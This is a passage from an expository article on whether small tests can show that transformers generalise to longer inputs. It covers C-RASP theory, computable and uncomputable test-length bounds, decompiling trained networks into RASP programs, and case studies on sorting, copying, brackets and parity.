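Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 items and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. One set of tasks involved 17 simple languages, each defined by a rule for which strings belong to it. The researchers found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised to the longer inputs on the 13 and failed on the other four. This is good evidence that the existence of a C-RASP program predicts whether ordinary training will produce a transformer that generalises, at least for small tasks and lengths up to three times those in training. However, the researchers chose their training settings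 partly by looking at results on inputs up to length 100, which someone who could check only short inputs could not do.

They also proved that no program of this kind can add n-digit numbers. When the numbers are written side by side, the distance between matching digits changes with their length. The two units digits are three places apart in 68+57 but four places apart in 668+557, so neither a fixed distance nor a repeating pattern can match up the digits in general. As a result, the idealised training never settles on one procedure for addition, and the transformers it picks must keep growing with n in some respect, such as depth, number of attention heads or precision. For addition in this format, a perfect score on three-digit sums is therefore weak evidence about ten-digit sums, even if training works ideally.

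Copying strings that contain repeated parts has the same problem. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that, for any one length, one can build a transformer that copies every string of that length. But success at one length doesn't make it likely that training will find a method that works for all lengths.

Writing out intermediate steps helps less than the earlier argument suggests. Kraus and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program can generate the steps using a fixed set of symbols, then constant-depth threshold circuits can already solve the task. The steps still add power in principle, but Huang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't extend to it. One obstacle is finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Kraus and colleagues get around this by giving each memory location its own label and recording only changes. If a location started at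 0 and the steps record three changes to 1 and two back to 0, the network can find its current value, 1, by counting the changes. The method needs more labels as the problem grows. In their experiments, it improved length generalization but did not make it perfect.

### How long a conclusive test must be

A tester needs to know what length is enough. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, define a quantity called length complexity. Let c be a limit on the size of a program's shortest description. The length complexity for c is the smallest length N such that:

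If two programs of size at most c agree on every input of length up to N, they agree on every input.

This scope is provably sufficient. Suppose one program describes what a network does, another gives the right answers, and both have size at most c. If the two programs agree on every input up to length N, the network is right at all lengths.

Without the limit on size, no scope would be enough, because some version of quus would have its threshold just beyond it. Even with the limit, the threshold can be very large, because a program can store one million in only 20 binary digits. Each extra digit doubles the possible threshold, so the required scope can grow exponentially with c.

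Some kinds of program have much smaller bounds. A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only which of c states it is in. To fail only after 1,000 symbols, it would need about 1,000 states to count them. Chen and colleagues show that checking strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols is always enough to tell two such automata apart. For automata with 10 states, that means checking all 524,287 binary strings of up to 18 symbols, which a computer can do easily. With 50 states, there are about 6 × 10^29 strings, too many to check even though the required length is known.

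For any c there are only finitely many programs of size up to c, so N always exists, but there may be no way to calculate it. Chen and colleagues prove that an algorithm can calculate a sufficient length exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two programs always give the same answers. If we can calculate a sufficient length, we can decide whether two programs always agree by comparing them on every input up to that length. Conversely, if we can decide whether two programs always agree, we can list all pairs of programs up to size c, discard the pairs that always agree, and search for an input that separates each remaining pair. The length of the longest input found is sufficient.

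*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gives explicit bounds on how long a test must be for restricted transformers. The argument is much like deleting items from a failing list. Given a long input, Izzo, Nichani and Lee construct a short one on which the network and the correct procedure both behave almost as they did on the long one. If the two nearly agree on the short input, they must nearly agree on the long one. In the simplest case, a one-layer transformer's output depends only on the proportions of the symbols, so a string with 600,000 a's and 400,000 b's gives the same result as one with three a's and two b's.

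Their bound for one layer is the larger of two terms. The first grows with the square of the accuracy required and the sixth power of the number of different symbols. The second is 2^(p/γ), where p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and any lower one. Ignoring a constant factor, the second term is 65,536 when p = 16 and γ = 1, and about 4.3 billion when γ is halved. For two layers, the bound can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

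The bounds may be much larger than necessary. When Izzo and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks such as averaging every fifth symbol, the error rose as inputs got longer and then levelled off. Training on longer sequences lowered that level. This supports the idea that, for some tasks, behaviour on moderately long inputs can be used to predict behaviour on much longer ones.

### Why two layers have no computable bound

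Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length for C-RASP programs in general, even those of depth two. The same is true of two-layer transformers that round their numbers outside attention but not inside it.

Yang and colleagues' proof uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations with whole-number unknowns. No algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution. They show how to turn any such equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string exactly when the string represents a solution.

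They first break the equation into small steps of the form x = c, x + y = z or x × y = z. The value of each unknown is the number of times its letter appears in the string. C-RASP can check the first two kinds of step by counting and adding. Multiplication is harder because C-RASP has no operation for multiplying two counts, so the string has to lay out the multiplication. For 2 × 3 = 6, the string is as follows, with spaces only for readability:

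```
xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY
```

There are two x's, three y's and six z's. The program checks four things:

1. The letters y and Y alternate, starting with y and ending with Y.
2. All the x's come first, each z comes in the part of a block before y, and each Z comes between y and Y.
3. At every y, the number of z's so far minus the number of Z's so far equals the number of x's.
4. At every Y, the numbers of z's and Z's so far are equal.

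Together, these checks force every block to contain as many z's as there are x's. There is one block for each y, so the total number of z's is the number of x's times the number of y's. The full program joins the strings for all the steps and checks that each unknown has the same value throughout.

Suppose we could calculate a sufficient length for programs of each size. We could then compare this program with one that rejects everything by running both on all strings up to that length. If they agreed, the equation would have no solution, and if they differed, it would have one. We would then have an algorithm for deciding whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution, and no such algorithm exists.

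The equation u² − 61v² = 1 shows that the shortest input on which two short programs differ can be extremely long. Apart from the trivial solution u = 1 and v = 0, its smallest solution in non-negative integers is u = 1,766,319,049 and v = 226,153,980. A C-RASP program that checks this equation and also requires v > 0 would be short, but the shortest string it accepts would need more than 3 × 10^18 symbols just to represent u². On every shorter string, it would behave exactly like a program that rejects everything.

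This result is consistent with the explicit bounds because those apply to more restricted models. Chen and colleagues also give bounds for some C-RASP programs of depth two, but comparisons in those programs can't include a fixed number, such as the 4 in the bracket program. Izzo and colleagues assume that small changes inside the network never cause sudden jumps in its output. Checking that two counts are exactly equal seems to require such a jump. In real transformers, rounding can produce one, and so can layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network.

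### Fixed precision and compressed tests

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the uncomputable case may not describe real networks well. Yang and colleagues show that if a transformer also rounds its attention weights to a fixed number of bits, a sufficient length exists and grows exponentially with the size of the network. The matching version of C-RASP can compare a count with a fixed number but can't check whether two arbitrarily large counts are equal, so it can't carry out the multiplication check.

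The exponential bound is also tight, meaning that some programs require tests that long. One example accepts only the string with exactly 10^12 a's, and needs about 40 binary digits to store that number. A program that rejects every string gives the same answer on all other inputs, so only a test on that one string can tell the two apart. For a real language model, with thousands of numbers at each position, the bound is far too large to be useful for testing.

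But a complete test doesn't need every string up to that length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers strings with short compressed descriptions, such as "a, repeated a million times, then b". It proves that for fixed-precision programs and for C-RASP programs with a depth of one, it is enough to test strings with descriptions up to a certain length, which grows only polynomially with program size. The number of strings to test still grows exponentially, but the previous bound was doubly exponential. The scope then limits how complicated an input is instead of how long it is. Similarly, a tester who finds the number 1,000 in the code might try one list of 1,001 items.

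Zetzsche and colleagues use this to explain a result that seemed to contradict the theory. Parity is the task of deciding whether a string has an even number of a's. No C-RASP program can do this for all strings, but a program can do it for strings with at most k a's by listing the allowed totals, such as 0, 2 and 4. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will eventually generalise on parity when the number of a's is limited in this way, yet they fail even at k = 50. The list makes the program longer as k grows, so the number of training examples needed may be exponential in k. A program that checks whether a string has more than k a's only has to store the number k, and transformers generalise almost perfectly on that task. The exponential figure is an upper bound, so it is consistent with the failure on parity but doesn't prove that too few examples caused it.

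### Ordinary code has no computable bound either

General-purpose programs have the same problem, so these results don't show that small tests are less reliable for transformers than for code. For any program M, one can write a second program that receives a list of n items and runs M for n steps. The second program sorts the list correctly if M has not finished by then, and returns a wrong answer otherwise.

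The second program always stops, and it sorts every list correctly if and only if M never finishes. If we could calculate a sufficient scope for sorting programs of each size, we could test the second program up to that scope and find out whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every M. A language such as Python can also express every C-RASP program, so the worst case for code is at least as bad as for C-RASP.

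The theorems therefore don't explain why small tests should work better for code than for networks. They cover every possible program, including sorting programs that wait for an unrelated program to finish, which programmers hardly ever write. In Marinov and colleagues' experiment, inputs of up to six nodes caught 99.3% of the planted faults in a search tree, even though no computable scope is enough for all programs. Any difference between code and networks must come from the programs that people tend to write and the networks that training tends to produce.

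The theory gives some information about what training finds, but not enough to determine how long a test must be. Huang and colleagues' experiments suggest that transformers often learn a general procedure when a C-RASP program exists for the task. But their theorem assumes that training fits every short input perfectly and keeps complexity near its minimum, and nobody has shown that ordinary training does this.

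A tester also has to choose a value for c. For a short hand-written function, the source code gives a small one. A network's weights also describe what it computes, but there can be billions of them, and any bound based on that description would be useless. If someone can show that a short program computes the same thing as the network, the bound can be much smaller. Researchers have recovered such programs from some small trained networks.

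## Small trained networks that learned a procedure for every length

Researchers have to recover a trained network's procedure from its weights to find out whether it works at every length. They could already turn a RASP program into a transformer, but they had no general way to do the reverse until *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for small transformers trained in the usual way. The programs recovered with this method are the most direct evidence so far that ordinary training can produce procedures that work at every length.

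### From weights to a short program

The method applies to networks built like GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019 with a learned table of positions. It first rewrites the network as a program that computes the same thing. The program starts with two variables, the symbol at each position and the position itself. The network adds the two together before the first layer, and an attention score is a product of two such sums. Multiplying out the sums, as in (a + b)(c + d), gives four terms: symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. Each term can be written as a table. The symbol-with-symbol table, for example, gives the score between a "k" at one position and a "d" at another, which can't be read directly from the raw weights.

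The rewriting continues layer by layer, with a separate variable for each route that information can take. In a network with four attention heads per layer, each variable can pass through any of the four heads or skip them, so one variable becomes five. The small network at each position then doubles the total, so each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. Each head also needs a score table for every pair of variables. A one-layer network of this kind becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network becomes one of 16,201,616 lines.

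Layer normalization rescales the network's numbers by an amount that depends on the input. The rewriting method has to replace this with a fixed scaling, and it fails if the replacement changes the network's answers too much.

The method then prunes the program. To test whether a part matters, it replaces that part's output with the same constant for every input and checks whether the answers change, which is a form of ablation. It tests many parts at once and looks for the smallest program that still behaves like the network. It starts with connections between whole components and tests single tables only after removing most of the network, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines. Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer and a four-layer network to find the most frequent letter in a string, and pruning cut both programs to the same three lines. Those lines give every position equal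 weight, use each letter's share of the total as its score, and pick the letter with the highest score.

The last step is to try to replace the learned parts with simple operations from a library. A table of scores might become "the position one place back", and the small network at each position might become "keep only the largest entry". This worked for about a third of the attention tables and a fifth of the operations at single positions. The researchers had to interpret the rest by looking at simplified tables or at samples of inputs and outputs.

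A decompilation counts as successful if the program's output matches the network's on at least 90% of random test inputs. The outputs must match at every scored position, so one different symbol in a copied string of 100 makes that input a mismatch.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a special transformer whose trained weights translate fairly directly into Python. Each attention head ends up picking a single item, and each arithmetic unit usually takes only two numbers. This design makes programs easier to extract, but the results are weaker evidence of what an ordinary transformer learns.

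### Which networks yielded programs

Huang and colleagues trained networks of one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 items and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. Training inputs started at random places in the position table, so training adjusted every entry. The researchers counted a network as generalising if it was right on at least 90% of inputs of 101 to 150 items. The tasks comprised 11 algorithmic problems, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, for which the network had to list the symbols allowed next at each position.

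| | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

These figures are for the network that generalised best on each task. They fit the RASP conjecture, which links length generalisation to whether a short program exists. They also go further than earlier experiments because the program comes from the trained weights.

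The three algorithmic tasks on which networks failed were addition, parity and copying strings with repeated symbols, all of which the theory predicts will be hard. The addition and parity results provide little evidence about networks that pass small checks, because a small check would have found errors in both networks. At the training lengths, the addition network got only half the sums right and the parity network got 94% right.

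### Copying a string without repeated symbols

In this task, the network sees a string such as `k d m r`, then a separator, and has to write the string again and stop. No symbol occurs twice in the string. The recovered program, in simplified form, is:

```
previous = the symbol one place back
match    = the position where previous equals the current symbol
next     = the symbol at match
```

The program computes `previous` at every position, so the `m` in the original string carries the label `d`. Suppose the network has already written `k d`. The current symbol is `d`, so the program finds the position labelled `d`, which holds `m`, and outputs `m`. A special rule makes the separator fetch the first symbol. After `r`, the string has no more symbols to fetch, and a fixed preference for the end marker stops the copying.

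We can show by induction that this works at every length, as with the `largest` function. Suppose that, for a string of any length, the program has copied the first k symbols correctly. The current symbol is then the kth. It occurs only once in the original string, so exactly one symbol comes right after it, and the program outputs that symbol, which is symbol k + 1.

Researchers had already found this mechanism in language models. They use the term "induction head" for an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and retrieves whatever came next. Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, but the presence of induction heads suggests that such models may contain short programs for particular tasks.

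The procedure fails if symbols repeat. If `d` appears once before `m` and once before `r`, two positions carry the label `d`, and the lookup doesn't determine which one to copy. For strings in which single symbols can repeat but pairs can't, the researchers recovered programs that match the last two symbols instead of one. If there are only two different symbols, matching any fixed number k of them isn't enough, because there are only 2^k sequences of k symbols and a long enough string must repeat one. The network trained on strings of this kind copied none of the test strings of 101 to 150 symbols correctly.

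Much of mechanistic interpretability produces circuit diagrams, which show the connections between parts of a network that matter for some behaviour. For copying, the symbol to fetch could be anywhere in the string, so a diagram for four symbols would have connections to all four positions, and a string of five would need another diagram. The program replaces all these connections with one line, "the position where previous equals the current symbol", much as a loop replaces its rounds written out one by one. This line makes an argument about every length possible.

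### Counting brackets with proportions

One of the formal languages is the set of balanced bracket strings nested at most four deep, which the C-RASP program shown earlier also recognises. That program counts brackets, but a head that attends equally to all positions gives only proportions. The trained network overcomes this limitation by using the start-of-input marker, which occurs exactly once.

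After `(()`, the start marker makes up 1/4 of the input, opening brackets 2/4 and closing brackets 1/4. The opening share exceeds the closing share by 1/4, which equals the marker's share, so one bracket is still open. The network allows another opening bracket if the difference is less than four times the marker's share, and it allows the string to end if the difference is zero. The comparison is the same whether the string has 3 brackets or 3,000, though rounding would eventually hide the difference.

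The networks for maximum depths of 2 and 12 learned messier versions. In both, attention gives opening and closing brackets different weights, and other parts of the network compensate. This worked well up to length 150, but Huang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that such imbalances may cause errors on much longer strings. The program for depth 12 also contains an operation that favours ending the string when the marker's weighted share is low, as it is in long strings. Reading a recovered program can therefore reveal a possible size limit.

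### Arithmetic at a fixed size

Other researchers have found parts of arithmetic procedures inside trained networks but did not test different lengths. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the answer directly. The best of three runs with a space between digits got 89% of new problems completely right, while a single run without spaces got 1%. Spaces probably help because the network predicts each digit from the position just before it, and a space gives it a position used only for that prediction.

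In long multiplication, each column has a total and a carry from the column to its right. Satariyan and colleagues found that the network's activity at the space before a digit lies roughly on a ring, and that the carry determines the position on the ring. To test whether the network uses this position, they took the activity from a problem with a carry of 5 and put it into a problem with a carry of 10 and the same or nearly the same column total. For the thousands digit, the answer changed to fit a carry of 5 in up to 84% of cases, even when they made the swap just before the last of the six layers. For the next digit to the left, the same kind of swap worked in only 15% of cases, apparently because the network held most of that carry elsewhere until the last layer. The test also doesn't show whether the position represents the carry itself or the column total with the carry already added.

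This is decent evidence that a network can learn to carry, but every problem had four-digit factors. The largest carry in the data was 30, while multiplying two ten-digit numbers can produce a carry of 89. The experiment doesn't show that the ring would have a correct place for a carry that wasn't in the training data.

A well-known precursor has the same limitation. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The network represented numbers with waves, so adding two numbers amounted to adding two angles. The method is general because it treats all the numbers alike. But a clock with 100 numbers has only 10,000 pairs to add, so a tester can check them all, and no larger inputs exist.

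### Selection, sampling and missing programs

The decompilation results show that training can find one procedure for inputs of every length, but they give much less evidence of how often it does. For each task, Huang and colleagues trained networks with all 108 combinations of their settings and kept the one that generalised best to longer inputs. Choosing it again required testing at those lengths.

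They also chose one set of settings for each of the eight algorithmic tasks that could generalise. For each task, they trained ten networks that differed only in their seed, the random starting point of training. Of the 80 networks, 56 generalised. All ten did for sorting and for finding the most frequent letter, seven did for copying without repeats, and one did for counting from one number to another. The sorting result may depend on the training setup, since *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes networks that learn a different method.

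Failure to decompile a network is weak evidence that it has no general procedure. The method recovered programs for brackets with maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12, but failed at depth 3, where the network was right on every test string at every length. Depth 3 alone is unlikely to need a completely different kind of solution. The method failed there because it could not replace layer normalization with a fixed scaling, and this limit of the method reveals little about what the network had learned. Similarly, all ten networks generalised on copying strings without repeated pairs, but the method could decompile only seven.

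These successes are limited evidence, partly because the test inputs were random. One of the 14 languages on which a network generalised consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. No C-RASP program can recognise this language, yet the network made no mistakes up to length 150. Huang and colleagues suggest that their test strings may have been too easy. A hard string would end in a very long run of 2s, putting the symbol that matters far from the end, and random strings rarely do this. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a different bracket experiment in which some networks learned a faulty shortcut but used it only on inputs unlike their training data, which can make the problem hard to see from ordinary inputs.

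### Can the program stand in for the network?

A short program that computed exactly what a network computes would lower the bound on a conclusive test. A tester could often skip the test and prove the program correct, as with copying.

Before pruning, the program agrees with the network on every input if fixed scaling can replace layer normalization perfectly, but it may have 16 million lines, too many to read. Pruning makes the program readable, and the pruned version is accepted if it agrees with the network on at least 90% of random inputs. For most tasks, the test lengths were spread evenly up to 150, so a network could differ from its program on every input longer than 135 and still pass. The match score alone does not rule out such a large difference, though the separate accuracy tests make it unlikely for the best networks.

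The copying program shows the problem on a smaller scale. Replacing its learned parts with simple operations raised its accuracy from 93% to 100%, but it matched the network's output on only 94% of strings. So the program was right on some strings that the network got wrong, and someone who checked only the program would have missed those errors.

Simplification can also remove the features that limit a network to certain sizes. When Huang and colleagues replace a table of attention scores with a simple rule, they multiply the scores by 10,000. This makes the gap between the right item's score and the others so large that the right item would keep most of the attention weight in an input of any realistic length. The gap may be much smaller in the original network, so its attention could spread out on long inputs while the program's would not. Similarly, the rule "one place back" applies at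 any position, but the network's position table covers only a limited number of positions.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) gives a broader reason for caution. It compared networks with simplified versions of themselves and found that the two agreed less on tests of generalization than on inputs like those in training. Sometimes only the original generalized, and sometimes only the simplified version did. Huang and colleagues' programs are better supported because they matched the networks at up to three times the training length. But showing this required running the networks on long inputs, which a small check is supposed to make unnecessary.

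A recovered program can still guide testing. The copying program gives a reason to test repeated symbols, and the bracket program for depth 12 gives a reason to test very long strings. But a recovered program can't yet replace tests at those lengths. Using only inputs of up to 50 items, Huang and colleagues tried to decompile six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but did badly from 101 to 150. They succeeded with three, but the resulting programs did not match what the networks did on longer inputs.

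## Small trained networks that score perfectly and fail at other lengths

Two networks can have the same design, training data and perfect score but use different methods, one of which fails on longer inputs. Sorting is the clearest example. With one setup, only some networks can sort lists longer than those in training, although all ten of Huang and colleagues' networks, which used a different setup, could do so.

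### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

Khashayar Gatmiry, Nathan Henry and colleagues describe this split in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (October 2026). They trained transformers to take 16 different whole numbers in random order and write them from smallest to largest. If a network has just written 40 and the numbers still to come are 43, 51 and 90, it must write 43. Sorting therefore means finding the next larger number at each step.

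The transformers differed only in their random seed. Each had two layers, with one attention head per layer, and no positional encoding. In theory, one layer is enough for this task. Training went through about 246 million lists, and the networks reached 100% accuracy on lists of 16 early in training.

To find out which parts the networks used, the researchers switched off the attention in one layer at a time. No network could sort without the first layer's attention. When the second layer's attention was off, some networks still sorted perfectly, while the others got almost every list wrong. The researchers call the first group single-stage and the second group two-stage. Two-stage networks stayed almost perfect on longer lists, even when the list contained every number in the vocabulary, but single-stage networks did not.

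In a single-stage network, attention goes mostly to the next larger number and partly to others slightly above it. The later parts of the network seem to pick the right number out of this mixture, and can do so even when a wrong number gets the most attention. At the training length, an average of about 3.6 numbers each get more than 4% of the attention. On lists eight times as long, the average is 8.7, which presumably makes the right number harder to pick out.

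In two-stage networks, the gap between one number and the next affects which layer finds the next number. If the gap is small, the first layer often finds it alone. In most two-stage networks, switching off the second layer's attention does no harm when the next number is exactly one larger. At larger gaps, the network relies on the second layer. The researchers tested this by forcing each layer to attend to a wrong number. At a gap of 20, misdirecting the first layer's direct route to the output almost never changed the answer, but misdirecting the second layer almost always did.

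At medium gaps, the first layer seems to supply a rough upper limit, and the second seems to search between the current number and that limit. In one experiment, the current number was 250, and the researchers forced the first layer to attend to various larger numbers. The second layer usually attended to a number between 250 and the forced one. That number rose as the forced one did, then levelled off at about 300. This narrower search may explain why, at average gaps, the second layer's attention favours the right number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first layer's.

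### Crowded lists

The researchers attribute the failure on longer lists to the smaller gaps between numbers. If a list contains K different numbers from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in sorted order is (N + 1)/(K + 1). For numbers up to 256, this is about 15 in a list of 16, about 4 in a list of 64, and exactly 1 in a list of all 256.

Single-stage networks already have trouble with small gaps between numbers at the training length. For example, a single-stage network can't sort a shuffled list of the 16 numbers from 40 to 55, but a two-stage network can. The fault therefore comes from the small gaps, not from a size limit like the one in binary search. Lists of such closely spaced numbers are extremely rare among random short lists, but small gaps are unavoidable in the longest ones.

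An experiment that trained 50 networks at each of several lengths, with numbers up to 256, confirmed that the training length matters. On lists of 32 consecutive numbers, single-stage networks trained at that length got 89% of the numbers right, while two-stage networks got them all. When the training lists had 64 numbers, small gaps were common, and even single-stage networks made no mistakes on consecutive numbers.

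Longer training lists caused the opposite problem, because large gaps became rare. Every network handled gaps up to some size and failed abruptly above it, and this limit fell as the training lists got longer. Two-stage networks usually had a higher limit than single-stage ones. When the training lists had fewer than 16 numbers, no two-stage network generalised perfectly to the longest lists.

### Changing the method before training starts

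Which method a network learns depends partly on the size of its random starting weights. The researchers set the standard deviation of these weights to 0.01 in both layers, then raised it slightly in one layer or the other. They trained 100 networks in each condition on lists of 16 numbers from 1 to 128:

| Starting scale, layer 1 | Starting scale, layer 2 | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
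| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

Their explanation is that larger starting weights produce larger adjustments, so that layer learns first. If the first layer solves the task before the second has learned anything useful, little error remains to train the second.

Changing one starting value by 20% is therefore enough to remove every network that generalises, and accuracy at the training length doesn't reveal this. The closest comparison in code would be a compiler setting that replaced a working sorting algorithm with a faulty one. Someone who knows about the starting value can also use it to choose the better method, without training many networks and testing each on long lists. This isn't a complete solution, because with the second layer at 0.013, all the networks were two-stage but some handled long lists less well than others.

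Almost all networks were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, and most were two-stage when they went up to 512. With two attention heads per layer, every network generalised, even with only one layer. The failure is therefore specific to small networks with one head per layer, and the percentages in the table shouldn't be read as estimates for larger models.

### Finding the minimum and paying with coins

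When Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer to find the smallest number in a list, the single-stage networks generalised better, so a network that uses all its layers is not always safer.

Each list had 16 numbers from 1 to 4,096, with repeats allowed. Two-stage networks did poorly when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is rare in a list of 16 but common in a much longer one. Single-stage networks did better on those lists but worse on lists with repeated numbers.

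Repeats may cause trouble because of attention dilution. The more copies of the next smallest number a list contains, the further the minimum's attention score must be above theirs. The researchers suggest the extra layer helps two-stage networks handle this.

A third task was to pay an amount with coins by always using the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5 and 12 and an amount of 20, the network has to write the remainders 8, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Networks that relied more on the second layer tended to generalise better, but the link was weaker than in sorting, and many networks fell between the two extremes.

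Simplicity is therefore a poor guide to which network will handle longer inputs. Each method fails on some inputs, and how well it handles greater lengths depends on whether those inputs become more common. Small gaps become more common in long lists, which hurts single-stage networks in sorting and two-stage networks in minimum-finding. To predict the result, a tester would need to know the task as well as whether the network used one layer or two.

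### Random lists and complete checks

The sorting fault is almost impossible to find by drawing random lists of the training length. There are about 9.3 × 10^19 ways to choose 16 numbers from 1 to 128, and only 113 of them are runs of consecutive numbers, from 1–16 up to 113–128, so the chance of drawing one is about 1 in 8 × 10^17. A machine that tested a billion random lists a second would need about 26 years, on average, to draw one. The chance that any of the 246 million training lists was such a run is about one in three billion.

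A list with a shorter run among other numbers could also expose the fault. But single-stage networks had 100% accuracy on random lists, so such failures must be rare too.

Checking every list of 16 is hopeless. For shorter lists, both the odds and the cost of a complete check are far better:

| Numbers in the list | Random lists per consecutive run | All possible lists |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,709 | 2 million |
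| 4 | 85,344 | 256 million |
| 8 | 12 billion | 6 × 10^16 |
| 16 | 8 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^33 |

Checking every list of up to four numbers would cover about 258 million lists, only slightly more than the network saw in training. These would include every run of three or four consecutive numbers, so the check would be certain to find the fault if it appears on any of those runs. Marinov and colleagues found little difference between testing Java data structures on all small inputs and on random samples of larger ones, but the difference could be large for these sorting networks.

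Most of this advantage would come from the small size, though. A million random lists of three numbers would contain about 370 consecutive runs, so a random test would probably also find the fault if it occurred at that length. Checking every case matters more for faults that depend on one particular combination, such as a single pair of numbers that the network confuses.

The fault may not appear in such short lists. The researchers report that single-stage networks fail on consecutive numbers even at short lengths, but their detailed tests always placed the runs inside lists of the training length. The 89% figure, for example, comes from networks trained and tested on lists of 32. A network trained on 16 numbers might sort 40, 41 and 42 correctly because so few numbers compete for its attention, then fail on a longer run. Similarly, the planted fault in the search tree could not show up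 with fewer than six nodes.

Checking short lists could also raise false alarms about long ones. In a list of two numbers from 1 to 128, the average gap is 43, compared with 7.6 in the training lists. Even two-stage networks fail when gaps are large enough, so checking every pair would probably reveal mistakes in some networks that sort long lists almost perfectly. These mistakes would be real but would become rarer as lists grew, so the upward claim, that a fault on small inputs recurs on large ones, would be misleading here.

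A tester who suspects that small gaps are a problem can do much better than either method by testing each of the 113 runs of 16 consecutive numbers once. Without a positional encoding, input order hardly affects a single-stage network, so these lists would cover nearly every case of this kind at length 16. Zetzsche and colleagues' compressed tests would also include lists like these, since "the numbers from 40 to 55" is a short description. This case is strong evidence against relying on random samples at the training length. It only partly supports complete small checks, because nobody has shown how short a list can be and still reveal the fault.

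### Parity by counting

Checking every short string would probably work less well for parity, which is whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. A simple machine can compute parity for a string of any length by storing one bit and flipping it whenever it reads a 1. A transformer has too few layers to take one such step per symbol in a long string.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies how transformers imitate step-by-step machines of this kind. The paper calls a method a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the input length. Combining neighbouring steps in rounds, as in the example of the five cups, gives a shortcut for every finite automaton. Many automata, including the one for parity, have shortcuts that need only a fixed number of layers.

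The parity shortcut counts the 1s instead of flipping a bit for each one. Attention gives all the symbols equal weight, which yields the number of 1s, and the small network at that position then works out whether that number is odd or even. The last step is the weak point because, with the usual kind of units, the small network effectively needs a table that lists 0 as even, 1 as odd, 2 as even, and so on. Training can fill in the entries only for counts that it covers.

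Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was over 99% accurate on new strings of the same length. They then trained networks to compute parity on strings of 40 symbols, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and changed the test strings in two ways.

First they kept the length at 40 and changed the proportion of 1s. Accuracy fell as the count moved away from the counts usual in training. Only about one in 1.4 million random strings of length 40 has 35 or more 1s, so training gives a network little chance to learn those entries. The networks did even worse on low counts than on high ones. A count of 5 is common early in a training string but very rare at the end, and the networks had apparently learned to associate counts with positions.

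They also tested strings of up to 128 symbols, and accuracy dropped sharply beyond 40. Unfamiliar positions were part of the cause, since shifting the positions at random during training helped a great deal but didn't remove the problem. These results fit the idea that the networks were counting, although Liu and colleagues inferred the method from the pattern of errors, not from the weights. An LSTM, an older type of network that applies the same step to each symbol in turn, remained perfect in all these tests. A transformer did too if it wrote down the running answer after every symbol and attended mainly to recent ones.

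A tester could check all 131,070 strings of up to 16 symbols in seconds, but a parity network of this kind would probably pass. During training it had to give the parity after every symbol, so each training string also trained it on shorter strings, and these included nearly every combination of small counts and early positions. The sorting networks had no comparable training on runs of consecutive numbers. Small inputs are useful tests only if they include cases that training covered poorly, and for parity those are mostly long strings.

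### A limit set by the number of units

For one simple design, we can calculate where a transformer must fail at parity. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (Zhu and Chiang, 2026) considers a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no positional encoding. For strings of a given length, its small network receives only the number of 1s. Each unit's output in that network is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line. A plot of the network's score for "odd" minus its score for "even", against the share of attention on the 1s, is therefore a line with at most one bend per unit.

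With 8 units, the line has at most 9 straight pieces. Each piece can cross between "even" and "odd" only once, so the answer can change at most 9 times. But for strings of 10 symbols, the count runs from 0 to 10 and the correct answer changes 10 times. Even if such a network passed a check of all 512 strings of 9 symbols, it would get at least one string of 10 wrong, whatever its weights.

Adding units changes the length at which the network fails but doesn't prevent the failure. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer can compute parity at every length, even with several heads and a positional encoding. The proof uses the average number of symbols in a string of length n that would change the answer if flipped. For parity, this average is n, because flipping any symbol changes the answer. For a one-layer transformer,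 it grows only about as fast as the square root of n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so at some length it is less than n and the transformer cannot be computing parity.

They also construct a four-layer transformer that computes parity at every length using ordinary attention. So Liu and colleagues' deeper networks could have worked at every length with different weights, but training didn't produce those weights.

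### Small errors that grow with position

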